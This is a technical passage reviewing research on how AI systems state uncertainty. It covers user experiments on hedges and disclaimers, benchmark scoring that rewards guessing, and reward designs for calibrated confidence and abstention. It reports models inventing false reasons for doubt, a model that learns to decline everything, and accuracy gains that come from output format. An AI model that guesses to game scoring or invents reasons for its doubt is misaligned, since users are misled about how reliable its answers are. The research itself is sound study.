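Hedging every answer prevents users from accepting 4 wrong answers but also makes them reject 16 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good. Above that ratio, the system does more harm than good with or without the hedge, and users would be better off ignoring the system. The well-placed hedge leaves users with more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the hedge on everything. Even if a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right one does good, the benefit to users still exceeds the harm (67 − 5 × 10.5 = 14.5).

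Well-placed hedges depend on a good confidence signal. In this example, the signal flags 15 of the 20 errors and only 10 of the 80 right answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. The best methods in Wang and Zhang's comparison averaged 0.83, so few systems will do much better, and many will do worse. As the signal gets weaker, the results move towards the row for random hedges.

Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. A trust questionnaire can't distinguish them, because a low score may come from someone who rejects good answers as well as bad ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured reliance according to whether the advice was right. The changes researchers tried, including explanations and statements of uncertainty, improved appropriate reliance in seven experiments,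 worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

### Random hedges and well-placed hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and widely cited experiment that appeared to show that hedges help people catch errors. In it, 404 people were asked eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. All of them could search the web, and most saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot had given in July 2023, half of which were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge.

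| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but…" | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |
| AI with "It's not clear, but…" | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58% | 74% | |

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have a stronger effect than impersonal ones. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges in agreement and accuracy. But the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the evidence that first-person wording makes people more careful is weak. The clearest difference between the two hedged groups is that people were less willing to use a system that kept saying "I'm not sure".

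The hedges also appeared equally often on right and wrong answers, so people couldn't use them to tell which answers to doubt. They probably improved accuracy by reminding people to check. In the first-person group, people reported using their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. When the AI was wrong, a hedge raised their accuracy from 44% to 52%, and when it was right, a hedge lowered it from 92% to 89%. Overall accuracy therefore rises when half of the answers are wrong. If the effects were the same for a more accurate system, random hedges would lower overall accuracy once the system was right more than about 74% of the time. This figure is rough because it rests on exploratory results from eight questions.

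Later work tested whether the placement of hedges matters. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recorded conversations in which a person described a puzzle piece and GPT-4.1 picked one from a board the person couldn't see. Participants took the describer's role and decided whether to accept the model's choice, which was right about 36% of the time. The table covers the four groups that couldn't see the model's board.

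| The model's message | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With an exact description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and hedges on about half of the wrong choices | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and hedges where the model was most uncertain | 60% | 50% |

The exact description prevented many errors without expressing any doubt. Someone who asked for a pink spiral and reads that the model placed a blue one can see the mistake at once.

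Hedges on wrong choices prevented about as many errors again, but the researchers used the correct answers to place them, which a real system can't do. The last row shows a more realistic test, in which the model's own uncertainty determined the hedges. Of the hedged choices, 69% were wrong, hardly more than the 64% expected from random placement. Hedging a right choice cut its acceptance from 87% to 49%. Overall, people were no better at telling right choices from wrong ones with these hedges than with the description alone.

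The two experiments suggest that a hedge carrying little information can still help people who can check the answer, as participants could in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Participants in the puzzle experiment had only the message and could not check the answer, and the poorly placed hedges did not help them. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test.

### Showing doubt about parts of an answer

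A long answer may contain ten sound claims and one doubtful one. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it helps to show users where the doubt lies. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong, along with links and a search box. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's uncertainty in one of three forms:

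- per answer, as a bar with one score
- per relation, as a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score
- per word, with darker red behind the words to which the model gave lower probabilities

None of these displays made people's answers significantly more accurate. The word shading made people agree with the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They agreed 73% of the time, compared with 67% for people shown no uncertainty information. One possible reason is that most words in fluent prose have high probabilities, so most of the text stays unshaded and looks confirmed, even though a highly probable word can be part of a false claim.

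The diagram, by contrast, left agreement unchanged, but people clicked links for 32% of the questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. They apparently took the breakdown as a substitute for checking, even though the model that wrote the answer had also produced all the scores. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarised the key information. The diagram also made people less confident in their own answers, as did the single score to a lesser extent. Encouragingly, people who saw the diagram searched more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

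Villavicencio and colleagues give different figures for some of these behaviours in their text and in a table, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. The displays also differed in appearance and in how they estimated uncertainty, so the level of detail may not fully explain the effects. No group saw an ordinary sentence that expressed doubt about a single claim, such as "The dose is standard, but I couldn't confirm the interaction with alcohol."

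### When users question an answer

People in an experiment know that someone is watching how they treat each answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) instead examined 489,283 exchanges from real conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, all from 2025 or earlier. A language model classified the user's next message as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it ("The notice says Monday"). When the answer contained something to check and the user engaged with it, the user checked or challenged it 28.7% of the time.

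Uncertain wording made little difference to how often users checked or challenged answers. After answers with hedges, the ratio of checks to acceptances was 10% higher and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 4% higher. For example, if users check 100 unhedged answers for every 500 they accept, they would check about 110 hedged answers for every 500 they accept. In conversations about technical problems, hedges were associated with slightly more checking and fewer challenges. Users were much more likely to check or challenge an answer when the system refused part of a request. Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations, and in the most sceptical tenth of the longer ones, users questioned at least 70% of the answers.

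These figures don't show what effect hedges have, because models may hedge more on hard questions, where users might doubt the answer anyway. The records also leave out users who clicked a link or searched elsewhere without saying so. Still, the figures give no reason to expect that "might" or "possibly" will lead many users to look for evidence.

Even users who wanted to check an answer often had little to inspect. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. The software that detected these appeals was right only about two-thirds of the time, and the saved conversations had lost some sources. Even after correcting for the detection errors, Biswas and Lin found about 16 appeals to authority for every web address. A phrase like "according to official guidance" suggests that the system has checked a source without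 helping the user check it.

A fixed disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help users tell them apart. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the concern that static disclaimers may not protect people enough when the stakes are high. Disclaimers may have some effect, since Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which statements about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. However, many of their own participants said they already knew that AI makes mistakes. A disclaimer that lowers acceptance equally for all answers would also have the same drawback as the hedge on every answer in the example above. A company may want a disclaimer for legal reasons but should not count it as telling users what the system doesn't know.

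### Drafting choices

The experiments support some choices about wording directly. Others only follow from them by reasoning.

| Choice | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge answers that are likely to be wrong and leave settled facts unhedged | Tested | Well-placed hedges reduced acceptance of wrong choices in the puzzle task, while misplaced ones made people reject right choices |
| Include details that the user can compare with what they know | Tested | An exact description exposed many wrong choices |
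| Keep explanations of doubtful answers short | Partly tested | Longer explanations raised confidence, but the experiment didn't shorten only the doubtful ones |
| Name the cause of the doubt | Partly tested | Wording changed the cause that readers inferred |
| Attach the doubt to the claim it concerns | Reasoned | The nearest test used diagrams and shading, with mixed results |
| Say how to check | Reasoned | Random hedges improved accuracy when people could search |
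| State the doubt before any advice that depends on it | Reasoned | Some experiments put hedges at the start of answers and one added them at the end, but none compared positions |

At the end of their experiment, Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system had expressed uncertainty. Among people who had seen "I'm not sure", 21% blamed the limits of the AI itself, compared with 7% of those who had seen "It's not clear". The second group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. A system can therefore say "I don't know" when the gap is in its own knowledge and "the studies disagree" when the evidence is weak. A few participants thought the system was protecting itself from blame, and giving a specific reason leaves less room for that suspicion. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes a human evaluation of explanations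 of where a model's uncertainty comes from in fact-checking.

The reason must also be real. In one question used by Steyvers and colleagues, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When prompted to sound unsure, it explained that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. A system that hedges before it has a reason may invent one. A reason is safer when it comes from something software can record, such as a failed search, an old page or two sources with different figures.

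Advice on how to check an answer should name a source and a question to ask. "Do your own research" is weak advice on a hard subject. One participant in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues reported checking everything carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the answers right.

### Rewriting an answer about a visa

In this invented example, a Canadian asks whether they can spend 80 days in Ruritania as a tourist and work online for their employer while they are there. The system has opened the immigration ministry's current page, which lets Canadian tourists stay for up to 90 days in a calendar year without a visa. The page doesn't mention online work. A law firm's website says that visitors may do it, and a travel guide says that they may not. A poor answer might read:

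> "I'm not an immigration lawyer, and visa rules can change at any time. It appears that you may be able to stay in Ruritania for up to around 90 days, although this could depend on your circumstances. Working online might possibly be allowed, but it's hard to say. Some of this information may be wrong or out of date, so please consult a qualified professional before making any plans."

Nearly every sentence contains a hedge, so the user can't tell that one half of the answer is well established and the other half is not. A better answer is:

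> "Yes, you can stay for 80 days without a visa, as long as you've spent no more than 10 days there already this year. The limit for Canadian tourists is 90 days per calendar year, according to the immigration ministry (link). I don't know whether you can work online during your stay. The ministry's page doesn't mention it, and the two other sources I found disagree. I suggest asking the Ruritanian embassy before you book: 'Can a tourist without a visa work online for a Canadian employer?'"

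The revised answer states the 90-day limit without a hedge because the system has just read it on the ministry's page. It also drops "around", since a legal limit is exact and someone who stays 92 days has broken it. It replaces the vague "could depend on your circumstances" with a condition that the user can check against their travel dates. The only remaining doubt is about online work, and the answer gives the reason for that doubt and a way to resolve it.

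The rewrite also sounds surer about the 90 days, so it would mislead the user more if the system had misread the page. The developer should allow this plain wording only when software has confirmed that the page opened and a second check has matched the limit to the text. If the page failed to load, the system should say so and say that the limit needs confirming. For example, it could write, "I remember a limit of 90 days, but I couldn't open the ministry's page to confirm it."

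### Testing the wording on users

All the models in these experiments are now old, and a new one may make different errors and phrase its doubts differently. Developers therefore need to test their own wording with people who resemble their users. A useful test compares five randomly assigned groups:

- people who see the product's current answers
- people who see the same answers with one fixed disclaimer on all of them
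- people who see the answers with the proposed statements of uncertainty
- people who see as many statements, but on randomly chosen answers
- people who answer without the AI system

The randomly placed statements show whether placement helps or any reminder would work as well. A statement that names a specific cause won't make sense on a different answer, so someone has to write a replacement that fits. The group without AI matters because such a group did best in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Since some participants will see misleading statements, the researchers should tell everyone the correct answers at the end.

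The answers used in a test should come from the real product and be wrong about as often as they are in normal use. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested error rates of 10%, 30% and 50% on 577 people, who used the AI less when they saw more errors. A test in which half of the answers are wrong will probably make people warier than they would be in normal use.

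A realistic error rate requires more participants. If 10% of the answers are wrong and each person sees 20, each person judges only two wrong answers. Detecting a fall in the acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 45% takes about 170 such judgements per group, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. Two judgements by the same person tend to be similar, which raises the number to about 205, or just over 100 people per group. The test should also include many wrong answers. Two of the experiments above used only four, so their results may depend heavily on those questions.

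| Outcome | How to measure it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Count accepted right answers and accepted wrong answers separately | Both fall by about the same proportion |
| Errors without a hedge | Track how often users accept them | Acceptance rises, because users take the absence of a hedge as a guarantee |
| Decisions | Score users' final answers, with more weight on harmful errors | They are no better than with the current answers, or worse than without AI |
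| Checking | Log clicks and searches, and record which claim they concern | Checking falls but decisions don't improve, or users check only settled claims |
| Understanding | Ask which claim was doubtful, why, and what to do next | Users name the wrong claim or think the system is just avoiding blame |

Developers shouldn't rely on users' reports of whether they checked an answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people said they had based 64% to 72% of their answers on reading the linked sources, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35% of the questions. A trust questionnaire is worth including as a secondary measure, because people may stop using a system they find evasive.

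A single session can't show whether users stop noticing the statements or learn to rely on them. Poelitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which a system's observed accuracy affected acceptance more than its stated confidence did. The developer should therefore repeat the measurements after several weeks of use, separately for each language the product supports.

Before the test starts, the developer should also decide how many right answers users may lose for each wrong one they avoid. In the 100-answer example, users lose 5 right answers and avoid 7.5 wrong ones when the hedge is well placed, but lose 16 right answers and avoid 4 wrong ones when it is on every answer.

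## Training models to state their limits

Prompts and rewriting systems add statements of doubt to the answers of a model that wasn't built to make them. Developers can also train a model to state its limits unprompted, but they have to change what they reward, because ordinary training and testing favour guessing over admitting ignorance.

### Why guessing pays

Some errors arise in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only if it appears in the training text. The paper shows that if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This is because the number of birthdays that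 appear once indicates how many never appear at all. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" always scores 0. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, a language model grades the replies, and its instructions may lead it to mark "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains invented details. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, since guessing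 still has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the same research, shows how misleading accuracy can be by comparing two models on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions mentioned earlier.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

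On this test, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI released the newer model despite its lower accuracy, so the incentive to guess can be overcome.

### A penalty that sets a threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a penalty to existing benchmarks and announcing it in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence that the test demands. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

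$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. An answer with an 80% chance has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and is worth giving. (The paper lists the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, guessing would pay above 67%.)

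On the table's figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score higher than o4-mini at any threshold above about 4%. At a threshold of 50%, where a wrong answer loses 1 point, gpt-5-thinking-mini would average −0.04 points per question and o4-mini −0.51. Both would have scored higher by declining every question. But the models weren't told of any such penalty on SimpleQA, and they might have guessed less if they had been.

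Stating the threshold lets one model adjust its caution to each use. An evaluator can check this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and seeing whether errors fall as the threshold rises. Nature published a later version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

The rule marks answers only as right, wrong or declined. "It opened in 1931" and "It probably opened in 1931, but check with the council" receive the same mark, so the penalty can teach a model when to decline but not how to express intermediate levels of doubt.

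### Rewards for honest percentages

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to follow each answer with a probability that it is right. The reward is

$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2$$

where q is the stated probability, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the squared error used in the Brier score.

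Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on some kind of question. If it states 70% confidence, its reward is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 for each right answer and −0.7² = −0.49 for each wrong one, an average of 0.49. If it states 100%, its reward is 1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one, an average of 0.40. Stating 50% also lowers the average, to 0.45. In general, a model that is right with probability p and states confidence q has an expected reward of p² − (q − p)², which is highest when q equals p.

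The reward for correctness keeps a model from benefiting from deliberately wrong answers. If only the squared error counted, a model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward this scores 0, while an honest attempt with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average. Some other penalties for miscalibration would make deliberate errors score better than some honest answers. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, an honest answer at 50% would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, compared with 0 for a deliberate error.

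Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with accompanying paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer, so that the model would often lack evidence. They compared the trained model with the same model trained on correctness alone.

| Test questions | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
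| HotpotQA | Correctness and honest percentages | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets | Correctness and honest percentages | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only on correctness was wrong 37% of the time on HotpotQA and had an ECE of 0.37, so it must have stated nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer. The new reward corrected this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. The confidence percentages separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well (AUROC 0.69).

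The calibration carried over only partly to new subjects. An ECE of 0.21 is much better than the original model's 0.40, but percentages that are off by 21 points on average aren't good enough to show users. When Damani and colleagues asked the trained model the same question from an unfamiliar dataset several times, it also gave incompatible answers whose stated probabilities added up to more than 100%.

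Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. The trained model normally writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it gives a percentage. Without the analysis, its replies were less than half as long, and its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, still far below the 0.37 of the model trained on correctness alone. Asking that model to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

### Doubt during the reasoning and at the end

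Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained one version of a model to give a final confidence score and another to write an "uncertain" marker whenever a step in its reasoning looked unreliable. The final score comes too late to change the answer, but software can respond to the marker by running a search before the model answers.

The reward for the final score is algebraically the same as the one in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. On factual questions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that stated 36% confidence in every answer would score about 0.23, so this model had also learned to state higher confidence in answers that were more likely to be right.

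The rewards for the marker version were as follows, with an extra penalty for using the marker more than twice.

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

With these numbers, if an answer has a probability p of being right, the model's expected score is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher score on average when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. Developers can change the numbers to raise or lower this threshold.

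After training, 59% of wrong answers came with a marker, up from 38%. Accuracy across six datasets also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the model may not have known more. The grader looked for a final answer line, and the share of replies with one rose from 59% to almost 100%. If replies without that line counted as wrong, the original model was right in about 30% of the replies that had one, which is close to the trained model's accuracy.

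Guo and colleagues then used each signal to decide when to search, on 500 questions from each of five datasets. Searching for every question raised accuracy only from 25.9% to 28.4%, and on TriviaQA it lowered accuracy from 54.8% to 43.0%, presumably because poor documents led the model to abandon good answers. The version with a final score reached 41.6% accuracy while searching for 48% of the questions, and the version with the marker reached 40.9% while searching for 61%. Some of the gain may come from the training itself rather than from better-timed searches. Still, the results favour a final score for deciding whether to trust or check a finished answer. The marker is more useful when an agent needs to stop before it acts on a doubtful step.

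### Teaching a model to decline

In the simplest kind of abstention training, the developer asks the model thousands of questions, keeps the right answers, replaces each wrong one with "I don't know", and trains the model on the result. A method called R-Tuning works this way. But some right answers are lucky guesses, and the model may get a question wrong that it usually gets right. Training on these cases teaches the model to guess at some questions and to decline too many that it could answer.

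*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) removes the doubtful cases before training. It trains a simple classifier on the model's hidden states to separate questions the model gets right from ones it gets wrong, then keeps only the 25% of training questions furthest from the classifier's boundary. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, trained on TriviaQA. "Answering" measures how well the model answers questions it originally got right, and "declining" measures how well it abstains on the others. Both are F1 scores out of 100.

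| Test questions | Score | Prompt only | R-Tuning | Doubtful cases removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answering | 78.7 | 77.3 | 80.9 |
| TriviaQA | Declining | 35.3 | 71.6 | 73.7 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | Answering | 61.4 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | Declining | 56.3 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| SciQ (science) | Answering | 83.3 | 69.9 | 81.9 |
| SciQ (science) | Declining | 5.6 | 58.2 | 58.5 |

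On the two unfamiliar datasets, R-Tuning made the model much better at declining to answer but lowered its answering score by 13 or 14 points. Removing the doubtful cases reversed most of that drop on science questions and about half of it on search queries, without making the model worse at declining. The gains were smaller for Qwen3-8B, whose answering score on SciQ fell from 86.5 with R-Tuning to 81.8 without the doubtful cases.

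Reinforcement learning can teach a model to decline without needing a label for each question. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate value c for a safe fallback, such as declining or undoing a change. This is the threshold penalty on a different scale, because trying has a higher expected reward than the fallback only when the chance of success is above c.

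In practice, this reward can ruin a model. A small model solves few problems early in training, so if declining earns 0.4, it gains more by declining than by trying. Soon it declines everything and no longer produces the successes it could learn from. This happened to Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems. Arora and colleagues therefore maximise a different quantity for each problem:

$$(1-c)\,\log P(\text{success}) + c\,\log\big(1 - P(\text{error})\big)$$

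The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rare, so training keeps pushing the model to attempt some problems. With this change, the same small model finished training with a 21% success rate and a 58% abstention rate.

They also trained a single Qwen3-4B model to follow prompt instructions for five levels of caution. On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, the most cautious level cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems, while the share it solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points. These figures imply that at most two-thirds of the answers it did give were correct. A user would still need to check its answers, but would have far fewer wrong ones to catch.

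The training used only mathematics problems, but the caution carried over to AbstentionBench, the broad set of unanswerable questions described earlier. The F1 score for abstention rose from 0.47 at a low level of caution to 0.68 at the highest. Qwen's own instruction-trained model of the same size scored 0.59. In a separate Minesweeper experiment, a reward for stopping safely raised the win rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and reduced losses to mines from 17.0% to 6.0%. Arora and colleagues have not tested the method on coding agents or long tasks, where a safe fallback could prevent the most damage.

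The trained model often gives a reason for declining, but the reason needs separate checking. The reward depends on whether the model declines, not on the reason it gives, so this training doesn't ensure that the reason is true. In one reply, it gave the reason that it couldn't solve the problem by hand in the time allowed, which sounds more like an exam candidate's explanation than an account of what went wrong.

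### Raters who dislike hedges

Many developers also train chatbots on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike hedging, this can undo training that rewards the chatbot for admitting uncertainty.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found signs of such a bias. An open reward model gave plain answers to questions about capital cities an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for answers that expressed certainty and −1.86 for hedged ones. In the preference data used to train it, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. That difference is small, and the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. But GPT-3 and Llama 2 models also used more hedges than expressions of certainty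 before training on human feedback, and fewer afterwards. People in the same research relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers marked as certain, so a model that drops its hedges can lead users to rely on answers it is unsure of.

Later tests have mostly confirmed the bias. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research that found a preference for high certainty both in a reward model and in a chatbot trained directly on preferences. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in *One Bias After Another*. They tested five reward models, including the one from 2024 and several of the highest-ranked recent ones, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers and changing nothing else. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the right answer was hedged, the models'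 accuracy in choosing it fell by 22.6% on average.

Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates hedged answers from plain ones, and removing it. General accuracy on a standard benchmark stayed at 70.1%. A similar correction for stated confidence had mixed effects. At full strength, it raised the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred and whether the answer was correct from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Fein and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the corrected reward models, so the benefit to users is unproven.

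AI raters can have the opposite bias. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a dataset in which GPT-4V rated replies about images. When the two replies in a pair were of similar length, the preferred replies contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the others, especially "suggests" and "suggesting". A model trained on these ratings could learn to use such words in its descriptions whether or not it has reason for doubt.

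Developers should test their raters, human or AI, with pairs of replies that differ only in a hedge. Good raters prefer the plain version when the answer is right and the hedged version when it is wrong. A rater who always prefers one style will teach the chatbot that style.

### Surface patterns and lost accuracy

A model can also learn to decline questions for the wrong reasons. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on refusals may teach a model which questions look unanswerable without teaching it to judge its own reasoning. This risk is real, because in some of the datasets described earlier, a classifier could pick out most of the unanswerable questions from their wording alone.

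An alternative is to train the model to compare two solutions to the same problem and judge which reasoning is more trustworthy. In one study, a model trained on about 70,000 comparisons labelled by a larger model, and then had ordinary mathematics training. At 14 billion parameters, it did 2.2 points better at mathematics and 5.6 points better on AbstentionBench than a model given only the mathematics training.

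Li and colleagues also say that ordinary mathematics training makes a model's ability to abstain collapse, but their figures are mixed. The 14-billion-parameter model's abstention score fell from 70.2 to 64.7 when the prompt told it to abstain if necessary, but rose from 54.2 to 60.8 without that instruction.

Training on written examples seems more likely to reduce accuracy than training with rewards. In one version of their mathematics experiment, Damani and colleagues first trained the model on 500 solutions with analyses of uncertainty written by another model. On other subjects, this lowered ECE from 0.25 to 0.18 but also lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%. Guo and colleagues found that two methods that trained a model to copy target confidence levels reduced its accuracy from 24.5% to 21.1% and 22.4%, whereas their reward-based method raised it to 27.4%.

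A developer who trains a model to express doubt should keep several whole subjects out of the training data and test the model on them before release. The test should compare the model's accuracy and calibration with the original model's, because a model can become better calibrated while giving fewer right answers. On each subject, the model's Brier score should also be lower than it would be if every answer had the same stated confidence, equal to the model's accuracy on that subject.
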